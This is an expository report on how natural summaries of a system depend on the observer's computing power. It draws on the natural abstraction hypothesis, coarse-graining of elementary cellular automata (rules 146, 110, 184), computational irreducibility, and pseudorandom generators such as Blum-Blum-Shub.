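# How natural summaries of a system depend on the observer's computing power

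## What a summary is, and three ways it can depend on the observer

A short description of a large system is often enough to predict its behavior. An engineer can calculate how hard a gas will push on a piston from the gas's temperature, volume and amount, without knowing where any molecule is. Physicists, statisticians and computer scientists have studied where such descriptions come from. Artificial intelligence researchers now study this too, because they want to know whether a machine that learns about the world by itself will arrive at the same descriptions as people.

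The natural summary of a system depends partly on the system itself, because some of its details matter for what happens later and elsewhere, while most do not. It may also depend on the observer, who can measure and calculate only so much. The question here is how much the limit on calculation shapes the summary.

### From microstate to abstraction

John Wentworth, who works on formal theories of abstraction, used a water bottle as an example in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. The bottle contains roughly a mole of particles, about 6 × 10²³. Its microstate is a list of what every particle is doing. But describing where the bottle is takes only about six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. A lid that opens and closes adds a few more.

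Those six numbers sort the microstates into groups. All arrangements of particles that put the bottle in the same place at the same angle go into one group, and an observer who tracks only the group has coarse-grained the system. Shalizi and Moore point out in *What Is a Macrostate?* that any measurement of limited precision does this automatically, since many microstates produce the same reading.

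A summary is a quantity computed from the microstate that keeps what some prediction needs and drops the rest. The six numbers are a summary. An abstraction is a summary, or a concept built on one, that an observer uses in place of the details. For example, someone who moves the bottle to another table thinks of it as a solid object rather than as particles.

Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, argues that how good an abstraction is depends on the questions, or queries, one wants to put to it. To test an abstraction, he uses the summary alone to construct the most random system compatible with it, then puts the same query to this stand-in and to the real system. The gap between the two answers is the abstraction's "leak". The bottle's six numbers leak very little if the query is whether the bottle will fit on a shelf, but they leak badly if it is whether the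 water will freeze overnight, because they leave out the temperature. Millidge also notes that every coarse-graining is an abstraction, but not every abstraction is a coarse-graining. The frictionless slope of school physics, for example, leaves out friction rather than grouping the microstates of a real slope, and it still gives good answers when friction hardly affects the query.

### The natural abstraction claim

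According to Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, the information about a physical system that matters far away fits, for most systems, into a summary much smaller than the system. Under the hypothesis, a wide range of minds will also converge on roughly the same summaries, which are mostly the ones people already use.

The argument for it relies on noise and chaos. Wentworth's example is a table of perfectly elastic billiard balls. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty in a ball's direction, so thirty collisions multiply it about a billionfold, and an initial error of a nanometre soon ruins any forecast of the balls' positions. But their total energy stays the same. Wentworth has a theorem that, in worlds where influences travel only from neighbour to neighbour, the only information that survives over long distances is information that each step conserves almost perfectly.

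Nothing in that argument refers to the observer. There is also evidence that observers converge. Babies learn a word from one or two examples, although the number of conceivable ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" is, on Wentworth's estimate, two to the power of two to the power of a million. Neural networks also seem to contain many concepts that people recognise. But babies and adults have much the same brain, and most networks learn from material that people made. *An ontology of representations limits of universality* raises this objection, arguing that what current AI systems converge on may be the human-scale world as filtered by human instruments and theories. Agreement among observers with similar limits is weak evidence about observers with different ones. It therefore remains open whether the dynamics alone fix the summary or the observer's computing power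 also helps to fix it.

### Measuring, computing and wanting to know

It is easy to run three kinds of observer-dependence together.

A summary can depend on what the observer can measure. In Shalizi and Moore's account, an observer starts with some set of measurable quantities. If their present values predict their future values as well as the whole past record would, the observer can stop. If not, there is a hidden variable to find, and the observer adds quantities until the present values are enough. For example, a magnet's response to a field depends on the fields it met earlier, but once the observer adds its present magnetization to the description, that history is no longer needed. The observer's instruments affect only the choice of starting quantities, and the system's dynamics determine what must be added. Shalizi and Moore's definition does not consider how much computation the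 calculation takes.

A summary also depends on what the observer wants to know. A whale's body is easier to understand by comparison with fish, and its metabolism and genes by comparison with mammals, so a naval architect and a geneticist could reasonably classify it differently. Shalizi and Moore make the same point about fluids. One accurate description tracks the density at each location, and another tracks only the totals. The two coexist because people use them to answer different questions.

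A summary depends on computing power when two observers with the same data and the same question would use different summaries because they can carry out different amounts of calculation. This report is about that kind of dependence. It is harder to isolate than the other two, because in everyday life a person with a better computer usually has better instruments as well.

### Three random bits

A small example shows the difference between measuring and computing. Toss three fair coins and write each result as a bit, 0 or 1. Let Y be the parity of the three bits, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even.

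| Number of ones | Patterns | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 2 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 |

Suppose one observer sees only the first two bits and has unlimited computing power. Whatever those bits are, the missing bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and changing it flips Y, so the chance that Y is 1 is still one half. No calculation can improve on this, so to predict Y better the observer needs another sensor that reads the missing bit.

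Another observer, the linear observer, sees all three bits but can only give each bit a separate weight and add up the results, so its forecast for Y has the form a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃. Y is 1 in exactly two of the four patterns with x₁ = 1, and in exactly two of the four with x₁ = 0, so the first bit on its own doesn't help predict Y. The same is true of the other two bits. Since the coins are independent, no combination of weights helps either, and the forecast with the smallest average squared error is the constant one half, the same forecast a person would make with no data.

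Letting the linear observer multiply bits together in pairs changes nothing, because any two bits are uninformative about Y. With the product of all three bits it can write

Y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃

and it is right every time. It needed no new measurement, only one more permitted operation.

What a limited observer can find depends on exactly how it is limited. If the linear observer may add up the bits and then apply a cutoff, guessing "odd" whenever there is at most one 1, it is right in six of the eight cases. It can do this because the cutoff is itself a way of combining the bits.

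In a chaotic system, tomorrow's coarse state depends on finer and finer digits of today's state. Wentworth suggests picturing this dependence as the parity of a hundred digits, where changing any one digit flips the result.

### Bounded observers and the measurement of information

Forbidding multiplication is an artificial limit. Computer scientists usually limit running time instead. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of 100 bits, a method whose number of steps is the square of the length takes 10,000 steps. A method that tries every possible string of 100 bits takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would last about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. Polynomial time only roughly matches what is feasible, because it includes methods whose number of steps is the hundredth power of the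 length, which are impractical. But the definition does not depend on the make of the computer.

A bounded observer can carry out only a limited amount of computation. An unbounded observer is an idealisation with no such limit, but its data may still be incomplete, as in the case of the two-bit observer.

The standard measures of information assume an unbounded observer. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, three fair coins have 3 bits, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Entropy also measures how much a summary leaves out. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature and pressure, Shalizi and Moore put the entropy of the total internal energy at 33.3 bits and that of the microstate at 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits.

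Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. The first two coins have 0 bits of mutual information with Y, and all three together have 1 bit, which is everything there is to know about Y. Both values are the same whether or not the person holding the coins can work out their parity.

The data processing inequality is the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. The three bits carry 1 bit of information about Y. Their parity keeps all of it, but a note of whether ones are in the majority keeps about 0.19 bits. No processing can raise the information about Y above 1 bit for all three bits, or above 0 for the first two alone.

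The linear observer's forecasts go from useless to perfect when it receives the parity instead of the raw bits. Computing the parity leaves the mutual information unchanged, so it creates no information in the standard sense, but it makes the information usable to this observer. V-information captures that difference because it counts only the information that a stated family of predictors can use.

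### Refinement and replacement

When more computing power changes an observer's concepts, it can either refine or replace them. A refined concept survives as a function or an approximation of the new ones. For example, when people saw cells in wood under a microscope, they kept the concept of a tree and learned what trees consist of. A replaced concept has no counterpart in the new description. The three coins illustrate both cases. An observer who switches from recording the number of ones to recording the full pattern has refined the old concept, because the pattern determines the number. An observer who switches from recording the parity to recording only the first two coins has replaced the old concept.

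*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when an old concept is guaranteed to survive in this sense. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different internal concepts. For example, the parts could be two batches of 500 rolls of the same die, whose bias is unknown. Once the bias is known, the first batch gives no further information about the second, and the bias can be estimated closely from either batch alone. If a concept has both of these properties, any other set of concepts that fully explains the link between the two parts must determine it, because the explanation must contain whatever information the parts share. The converse also holds. The other agent could use the raw record of either batch as its "concept", so a concept that must be recoverable whatever the other agent uses has to be recoverable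 from each batch alone.

The theorem allows for approximation. In the worked example, a woman tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often. The bias determines her note to within about 0.12 bits.

However, this theorem assumes agents with unlimited computing power. One concept "determines" another if a mathematical function from the first to the second exists, no matter how hard that function is to compute. Three bits determine their parity in this sense, but the linear observer can't compute the parity from them. Two agents could satisfy every condition of the theorem even if one of them couldn't extract the other's concept from its own in any feasible time.

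### Three possible answers

The system's dynamics alone may determine the summary. In that case, chaos and noise destroy nearly all information, the summary is what survives, and extra computing power only helps an observer find it sooner. Observers with very different amounts of computing power would then settle on the same summaries. However, Wentworth notes that a system could encrypt its inputs, work internally on what looks like noise, decrypt its outputs and still behave optimally. He therefore expects shared concepts to come from some further pressure, such as the need for strategies that still work when the data change a little, and not from good performance alone.

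A more modest answer is that a system's dynamics determine which summaries are possible, and the observer's computing power selects among them. Wentworth has defended something close to this, with needs in place of computing power, in reply to readers of *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro*. A prehistoric tribe on an equatorial island may never use the concept of snow, but he holds that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. Any two people with an intuitive notion of snow would therefore have the same one, or else clearly distinct finer ones. Applied to computation, this would mean that more computing power lets an observer use summaries that a weaker observer cannot, without changing which summaries are possible. One of those readers granted that useful abstractions exist but not that they are unique, citing competing schools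 within a single science.

The most radical answer is that structure exists only relative to the amount of computation available, so whether some data contain a pattern has no answer until one states that amount. For the linear observer, Y is a coin toss unrelated to the three bits, and no forecast it can make will reveal a connection. More computing power may also make a summary unnecessary. An observer who could effortlessly follow every molecule might have no use for pressure.

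The parity example does not show which of the last two answers is right. Defenders of the fixed list can say that the parity was there all along, since an unbounded observer with all three bits finds it at once. They can say the same whenever a larger budget only adds a concept. That reply is much harder to make if a larger budget turns a good summary into a useless one, or changes which summary of the same data is best.

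## Cellular automata whose coarse behaviour is easier to predict than their details

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step, under one fixed rule. An observer can see every cell and knows the rule exactly, so any difficulty in predicting the grid comes from the amount of calculation. This makes cellular automata useful for studying the effect of computing power separately from the effect of measurement.

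Elementary cellular automata, the simplest interesting kind, consist of a single row of cells, each either 0 (white) or 1 (black). A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. Rule 146, for example, has the outputs 10010010, which is 146 in binary.

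| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Wolfram also sorted cellular automata into four classes by their long-run behavior. Class 1 automata settle into a steady state whatever the starting row, and class 2 automata produce repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 automata look random. In class 4 automata, small structures move across a regular background and interact in complicated ways. Rule 128 belongs to class 1, rule 146 to class 3 and rule 110 to class 4. There is no agreed procedure for assigning a rule to a class, and the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) call the assignment somewhat subjective in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*.

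### Computational irreducibility

Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, starts from the fact that simulating every step of a physical system always shows what it will do, but physicists usually look for a shorter calculation. Rule 128 has such a shortcut. A cell is black at the next step exactly when it and both its neighbours are black now, so it is black after 1,000 steps exactly when it and the 1,000 cells on each side were all black at the start. An observer can check those 2,001 cells without working out the rows in between. Rule 90, which replaces each cell by the parity of its two neighbours, also has a shortcut. After 1,024 steps, each cell is the parity of the starting values of the two cells 1,024 places to its left and right.

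A process is computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut. To learn its state after a million steps, an observer must run a million steps or do an equally long calculation. Wolfram conjectured from numerical experiments that most automata in classes 3 and 4 are irreducible. He also suggested that irreducible processes in nature make complex systems so hard to model, and later used irreducibility to explain the second law of thermodynamics.

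This definition is hard to make precise. Running times depend on the design of the computer, so it isn't always clear what counts as a faster method, or whether small speedups should count. In his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram accepted that irreducible systems can have some "superficial reducibility", but Israeli and Goldenfeld point out that the difference between superficial and true reducibility is not well defined. For example, *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) describes Rule 30 as almost certainly irreducible, yet finds nested patterns on one side of the picture the rule produces. Irreducibility may also depend on how one represents the problem, according to earlier work cited in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013).

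*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines a process as irreducible if every method of computing its state after n steps, f(n), has to follow roughly the same path as a simulation, through f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). According to *Explaining Emergence* (2023), "roughly" means that the method's intermediate results can differ from the true states, provided each can be converted into the corresponding true state in about the time a simulation takes for one step. Zwirn and Delahaye prove that no method can reach the nth state of such a process faster than simulation does. However, *Explaining Emergence* notes that nobody has yet proved that rule 110 meets the definition.

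*Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) reports that Neary and Woods proved a weaker result about rule 110, namely that predicting it is P-complete. The rule turns a 0 into a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 into a 0 if both neighbours are 1. It is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, recalls that these computations at first seemed to require exponential time, until Neary and Woods found a way to do them in polynomial time.

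The prediction problem is to find the value of one cell after t steps, given the starting row. Simulation solves it in polynomial time, since the cell depends only on the nearest 2t + 1 starting cells and computing it from them takes t² cell updates. A problem solvable in polynomial time is P-complete if every other such problem can be translated into it. Predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if many processors working together could do it in a number of steps that grows only as a power of log t, they could solve every polynomial-time problem about as fast. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, so *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* describes P-complete problems as the ones most likely to be inherently sequential.

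The theorem rules out only enormous parallel speed-ups, and only if the usual assumption holds, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) that computing a cell under rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* describes an automaton that simulates a computer slowly, taking, for instance, n² steps to reproduce n steps of the computer. Predicting the automaton is P-complete, but for rows that encode the computer, an observer could run the computer directly and finish in n steps.

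The difficulty also varies from rule to rule. *Complexity of Fungal Automaton Prediction* (2026) studies "freezing" automata, whose cells can change in only one direction. Fast parallel methods exist for predicting all the one-dimensional ones, but predicting a two-dimensional automaton built from one such rule is P-complete. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* proves that prediction is also P-complete for simple models of a fluid in which particles move and collide on a grid. All these results are about the exact value of a single cell, and they leave open whether a summary of many cells is easier to predict.

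### Israeli and Goldenfeld's method

Israeli and Goldenfeld argued that irreducibility is a problem for physics only if physicists want every detail, and they usually want much less. To test this, they looked for summaries of a cellular automaton A that behave like a simpler automaton B.

They first cut the row into blocks of N cells. An influence travels at most one cell per step, so a block's contents after N steps depend only on the starting contents of that block and the two next to it. Running A for N steps on every possible row of 3N cells therefore gives a complete table of how blocks change. This step loses no information, because the table distinguishes all 2ᴺ possible contents of a block.

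Next they choose a projection P, which discards information by replacing each block with a single coarse cell. With N = 3, for example, P could turn the block 111 into a black cell and each of the other seven into a white one.

Finally they check that evolving and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then evolving:

P(Aᴺ(row)) = B(P(row))

Here Aᴺ stands for N steps of A, and B for one step of the coarse automaton. The equation has to hold for every starting row. It fails if two groups of three blocks have the same projection but evolve into blocks with different projections, because B would then need two outputs for the same input. If the equation holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them. An observer who wants only the coarse picture can therefore project the starting row once and run B. With N = 3, B has a third as many cells and takes a third as many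 steps, so it needs one ninth as many cell updates as A.

Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition is a strict version of Shalizi and Moore's requirement that the present value of a summary should predict its future as well as the whole past record would. *Software in the natural world* (2024) studies such self-contained summaries for random processes and finds that some remain self-contained when the probabilities of the microstates change, while others do not. Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition does not depend on those probabilities, because it must hold for every starting row.

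### Reducing rule 146 to rule 128

Israeli and Goldenfeld's main example, which is easy to follow by hand, is rule 146 with N = 3 and the projection just described, in which only 111 becomes black. The table shows rule 146 applied three times to two different starting rows of nine cells. The rows get shorter because the cells at their ends lack a known neighbour.

| Steps of rule 146 | All cells black | One white cell |
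|---|---|---|
| 0 | 111 111 111 | 110 111 111 |
| 1 | 1111111 | 0001111 |
| 2 | 11111 | 01011 |
| 3 | 111 | 000 |

In the first case, three black blocks produce a black block. In the second, the first block counts as white because it contains one white cell, and the middle block becomes white. Both results agree with rule 128, which produces a black cell only from three black cells.

A short argument covers all 512 possible rows of nine cells. Under rule 146, only the patterns 111, 100 and 001 produce a black cell, so three black cells in a row must come from three overlapping patterns of these kinds. If the first pattern is 111, the second starts with 11 and must also be 111, and so must the third. If the first is 100, the second must be 001, and the third would then have to start with 01, which none of the three patterns does. If the first is 001, the second would have to start with 01,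 which is also impossible. Three adjacent black cells can therefore come only from five adjacent black cells. In the same way, those five can come only from seven, and the seven from nine. So the middle block turns black exactly when all three blocks were black, which matches rule 128.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, and it may be computationally irreducible. But its wide black regions grow or shrink according to a class 1 rule, whose outcome is easy to predict without simulating every step.

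### Relevant and irrelevant details

A coarse-graining can drop two kinds of detail. A detail is irrelevant if it soon stops affecting the cells. For example, in rule 146 with blocks of N = 6 cells, two pairs of blocks have differences that die out after a few steps. Merging each pair reduces the 64 possible blocks to 62 without losing information about the long-run behaviour.

A detail is relevant if changing it can keep altering the fine row, often over an ever wider area. Rule 128 can be much simpler than rule 146 because the reduction drops relevant details. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a small segment of a starting row in rule 146 without changing its projection. The difference spread without limit in a complex pattern, but the coarse row stayed the same. A coarse automaton that drops only irrelevant details still has to reproduce all the long-run behavior of the original, so it stays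 in the same class.

Which details are redundant depends on the coarse description someone has chosen, and Israeli and Goldenfeld remark that "redundant" is therefore a subjective term. In their longer sequel, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they ask whether the system or the observer determines the coarse description and, like Shalizi and Moore, answer that both do. The automaton fixes the set of valid projections, and observers choose from this set according to what interests them.

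An observer's computing power can also guide the choice of summary. The 62-value summary of rule 146 keeps almost everything, but its update table has 62³ = 238,328 entries, while rule 128's has eight. An observer with very little memory might have to use rule 128 even if it wanted more detail. An observer with unlimited computing power could run rule 146 itself and would need neither summary. The valid projections are the same for all these observers, which fits the view that a system's dynamics determine which summaries are possible and the observer's computing power determines which one it uses.

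### Results for the 256 rules

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including members of all four classes. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with the versions of them that swap left with right or black with white. They didn't know whether they failed because of limited computing power or for some deeper reason, though in a follow-up paper they suspected computing power. The rules that failed aren't simply the most complex ones. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, whose members are supposed to be simple, and they did find a coarse-graining for rule 110, which is universal.

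They also mapped which elementary rules reduce to which others for N up to 4. No rule reduced to one that appeared more complex. They proposed using the map to partially rank rules by complexity, since a rule must be at least as complex as any rule that captures some aspect of it. But zooming out doesn't always simplify a rule. Rule 105 reduces to rule 150 if a coarse cell is black whenever the two cells in its block match, and rule 150 then reduces to itself at every larger scale. Rule 90 also reduces to itself, although it is easy to predict for other reasons.

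Some of the summaries are ones a person might choose. Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, in which each black cell is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. One valid projection with N = 2 counts the cars in each pair of cells. The resulting three-value automaton tracks stretches of empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

The results for rule 110 are less impressive. With N = 5 it reduces to rule 0, which turns every cell white in a single step. The reduction works because rule 110 can never produce the pattern 01010. It can produce 010 only from 11100, so 01010 would require two copies of 11100, offset by two cells, and these would disagree where they overlap. If P turns 01010 into a black cell and every other block into a white one, the coarse row is therefore entirely white from the first coarse step onwards. The observer can always predict this correctly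 but learns almost nothing from it.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also found ways to merge some blocks of rule 110 without losing any long-run behavior. They could remove 1 of the 64 blocks of 6 cells, 22 of the 256 blocks of 8 cells and 1,131 of the 4,096 blocks of 12 cells. This eliminates only irrelevant details, so the reduced system is as complex as the original.

Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity. Their evidence that a provably irreducible system can have a useful, predictable summary is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew to have been proved universal, and its one predictable summary is trivial. Rule 146 has a better summary but has not been proved irreducible. They point out that one can run rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells and ignore the rule 110 half. This shows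 that a system can be irreducible and still have a useful, predictable summary, but only in a case where the two halves never affect each other.

A universal automaton by Albert and Culik, with 14 possible values per cell, is a better example. It reduces to a four-value automaton whose cells never change value, and their values show where three kinds of persistent structure are. But the original design left part of the update table undefined, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps with entries that leave a cell unchanged. This may have made such a summary easier to find.

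### Exact summaries and useful summaries

Even the reduction of rule 146 is less informative than it first appears, because for typical starting rows it soon predicts white almost everywhere while the cells themselves still look random. A coarse cell is black after t coarse steps only if 6t + 3 neighbouring cells were all black at the start. In a random row, the probability of this is 1 in 512 after one coarse step, 1 in 32,768 after two, and about 1 in 9 × 10¹⁸ after ten.

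In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney allowed the coarse automaton to make mistakes. They derived its rule from a sample of starting patterns instead of requiring agreement on all of them. They judged the result by the mutual information between the coarse row and the fine row. The table gives their figures for two summaries of rule 162 with N = 2, averaged over 50 random starting rows of 1,000 cells.

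| Coarse rule | Agreement with rule 162 | Information after 4 coarse steps | Information after 10 coarse steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 128 | Exact | 0.276 bits | 0.093 bits |
| Rule 170 | Approximate | 1.879 bits | 1.825 bits |

Rule 162 had an entropy of about 4.3 bits for each stretch of six cells. Its exact summary, rule 128, captures structures that soon disappear. Its approximate summary, rule 170, shifts the whole row one cell to the left at each step and captures diagonal stripes that last. After ten coarse steps, the approximate summary has about twenty times as much information about the fine row as the exact one. An observer who tolerates some errors would therefore choose a different summary from one who tolerates none, even if both have the same computing power.

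Exact coarse-graining is also difficult for systems that resemble real physics. *Coarse Graining of Partitioned Cellular Automata* (2019) coarse-grained lattice gases and found it difficult to keep the coarse rule deterministic. In several examples, a deterministic gas gave a coarse description with random transitions. Balduzzi's *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) grades coarse-grainings by how well they express an automaton's dynamics instead of sorting them into valid and invalid. *Visualizing computation in large-scale cellular automata* (2021) argues that a summary of a large automaton should both bring out interesting behavior and compress the description, and that earlier methods did only one of these.

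### The cost of finding a projection

An observer's computing power also limits which valid projections it can find. A block of N cells has 2ᴺ possible contents, and a two-valued projection colors each of them black or white. There are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 such projections to try, excluding the two that give every block the same color.

| N | Two-valued projections | Pairs of blocks | Three-block cases in the table |
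|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 64 |
| 3 | 254 | 28 | 512 |
| 4 | 65,534 | 120 | 4,096 |
| 5 | 4,294,967,294 | 496 | 32,768 |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2,016 | 262,144 |

Israeli and Goldenfeld could try every two-valued projection only up to N = 4. For larger blocks they used a method that needs less computation. It starts by treating a pair of different blocks as the same and checks whether the condition still holds. If the condition fails because two outcomes differ, the method merges those outcomes too, and it continues until the condition holds or all blocks have merged into one. Each merger after the first is forced, so trying every starting pair will find a valid projection if one exists at that block size.

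The huge numbers in the second column therefore overstate how hard it is to find some valid summary, because the number of pairs grows far more slowly. But merging as little as possible tends to give summaries like the 62-value version of rule 146, which save little. Finding a summary that is both valid and very short is much harder.

In *A Novel Algorithm for Coarse-Graining of Cellular Automata*, Magiera and Dzwinel (2014) reduced the computation needed to decide whether a rule has any coarse-graining. They found that the proportion of rules with one increases strongly with block size, which supports the suspicion that some earlier searches failed for lack of computing power.

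Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, worked on a different problem, finding a projection that connects two given rules. Their program assigns a color to one block at a time, fills in any colors that the earlier choices force, and abandons a partial assignment as soon as it breaks the condition for a valid projection. At N = 4 it needed about 79 million comparisons, compared with 16.7 billion for an exhaustive search. It covered all pairs of elementary rules up to N = 7 on an ordinary laptop. They estimate that trying every projection at N = 7 would take around 10²⁷ years at a thousandth of a second each.

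The search produced 56 new reductions, all at N = 5 or 6. Of these, 32 lead to the trivial rules 0 and 255, and another 12 lead to rule 204, under which no cell ever changes. It found no coarse-graining for the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld had been unable to coarse-grain. Song and Grochow had no way to prove that a rule has no coarse-graining at any block size, so a larger search could still find one.

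The computing needed to find a projection can depend heavily on where the search starts. When Song and Grochow looked for a projection from rule 29 to rule 51 at N = 7, one version of their program used about 1,353,000 comparisons and another used 241,000. When they happened to start with the block 1010101, the search took only 60. A good hint can therefore replace a lot of computation. It is an open question whether some brute-force search is unavoidable in the worst case.

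### Why large blocks might be simpler

Israeli and Goldenfeld were surprised to find so many coarse-grainings, because a projection has to satisfy far more conditions than it has adjustable parts. With blocks of two cells (N = 2), about a third of the elementary rules have a valid two-valued projection. Only about one in 16 million random automata with four values per cell, the same number as a two-cell block, has one.

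Israeli and Goldenfeld explain the difference by how little information the block tables contain. At N = 5, the table has 32,768 entries of five bits each, or 163,840 bits, but a short program can produce all of it from the eight bits of the original rule. They measure this by dividing the table's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces it, by the table's own length. Ignoring the fixed length of the code that expands the rule, the ratio for an elementary rule is at most 8/(N × 2³ᴺ). That is about 1 in 20,000 at N = 5, and it approaches zero as the blocks grow, whereas a typical random table has a ratio close to 1. They conjecture that this regularity makes valid projections more and more likely as the blocks grow, so that almost every automaton has a coarse-graining at a large enough scale.

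They have numerical evidence for this but no proof. In one experiment they generated random rules of limited complexity, usually 10,000 for each setting, and looked for two-valued projections. The success rate approached 100 percent as the complexity fell, even when they allowed only projections that turn equal numbers of values black and white, which excludes the trick that reduces rule 110 to rule 0. In another experiment they checked whether at least one block could no longer appear after N steps. The proportion of automata with such a block also approached 100 percent as N grew, but such a block only guarantees a reduction to rule 0, so this result is weak evidence that large-scale behavior has a useful summary.

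An observer may also fail to find a regularity that exists. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length but not its running time, so a low value does not mean that a bounded observer can detect the pattern. Rule 30's block tables have the same complexity bound as those of every other elementary rule, but neither Israeli and Goldenfeld nor Song and Grochow found a valid projection for rule 30.

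## Pseudorandom sequences: structure that efficient tests cannot detect

Nobody has found a useful summary of rule 30, but a longer search might find one. Cryptographers work with rules for which they have reason to expect every feasible search to fail. A pseudorandom generator computes a long string from a much shorter random string, called the seed. The output has a complete description only slightly longer than the seed, but no efficient test can distinguish it from a series of coin tosses.

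*Pseudorandom Generators* (Goldreich, 2008) contrasts pseudorandomness with two older theories of randomness. In Shannon's theory, a source of n-bit strings is perfectly random only if all 2ⁿ strings are equally likely. In Kolmogorov's, a string is random only if no program much shorter than the string produces it. A pseudorandom generator's output fails both standards, regardless of the observer. In the cryptographic theory, a source is random for a given kind of observer if no observer of that kind can tell it from coin tosses, so the same source can be random for some observers and not for others.

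### The distinguishing game

A game makes this definition exact. A referee gives a player a string that comes either from the generator, run on a random seed, or from fair coin tosses. The player knows the generator's program but not the seed, and answers "generator" or "coins". The player's advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

advantage = | P("generator" when the string comes from the generator) − P("generator" when it comes from coins) |

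A player who ignores the string has an advantage of 0, and one who never errs has an advantage of 1. A generator is pseudorandom if every polynomial-time player's advantage becomes negligible as the seed gets longer. "Negligible" means that for a seed of k bits, the advantage eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², 1/k³ and so on for every power of k. The player may run much longer than the generator, for instance for the cube of its running time. Goldreich warns that passing a fixed list of statistical tests is a much weaker property than pseudorandomness, because a generator that passes them all may still fail a new one.

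In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test exactly when no efficient method can predict its next bit noticeably better than a coin toss. One half of the proof is easy, since anyone who can predict the bits can tell the generator's output from random bits by checking the predictions against the string. Kalai (2025) gives a short proof of the other half in *Lecture 3*, a set of notes for an MIT cryptography course.

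Suppose the output has 1,000 bits and some player has an advantage of 0.1. We can mix the two sources by taking the first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin tosses. As i goes from 0 to 1,000, the player's rate of answering "generator" changes by 0.1 in total, so at some position, replacing the coin toss with the generator's bit changes the rate by at least 0.0001. Suppose the rate goes up. A predictor for that bit takes the true bits before it, guesses the bit at random, fills in the rest with coin tosses and shows the result to the player. It keeps the guess if the player answers "generator" and reverses it otherwise. Its prediction is right with probability at least 0.5001. The advantage has shrunk by a factor of 1,000, but dividing a noticeable advantage by a polynomial length can't make it negligible.

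### Squaring modulo 77

*A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Blum, Blum and Shub, 1986) proposed a generator that one can run by hand. Its modulus N is the product of two different primes that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. Starting from a seed, the generator repeatedly squares the current number and keeps the remainder after division by N. After each squaring, it outputs 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even. With N = 7 × 11 = 77 and a seed of 3, the calculation goes as follows.

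| Step | Square | Remainder | Output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3² = 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 9² = 81 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 4² = 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 16² = 256 | 25 | 1 |
| 5 | 25² = 625 | 9 | 1 |

The remainder is 9 again at step 5, so the output repeats 1001 forever. For any seed that shares no factor with 77, the first remainder is one of only 15 numbers, and each leads either to this same repeating pattern, perhaps starting at a different place, or to an endless run of ones. A player can therefore tell the output from coin tosses by checking whether bits 5 to 8 repeat bits 1 to 4. The generator's output always passes this check and coin tosses pass it one time in 16, so the player's advantage is 15/16.

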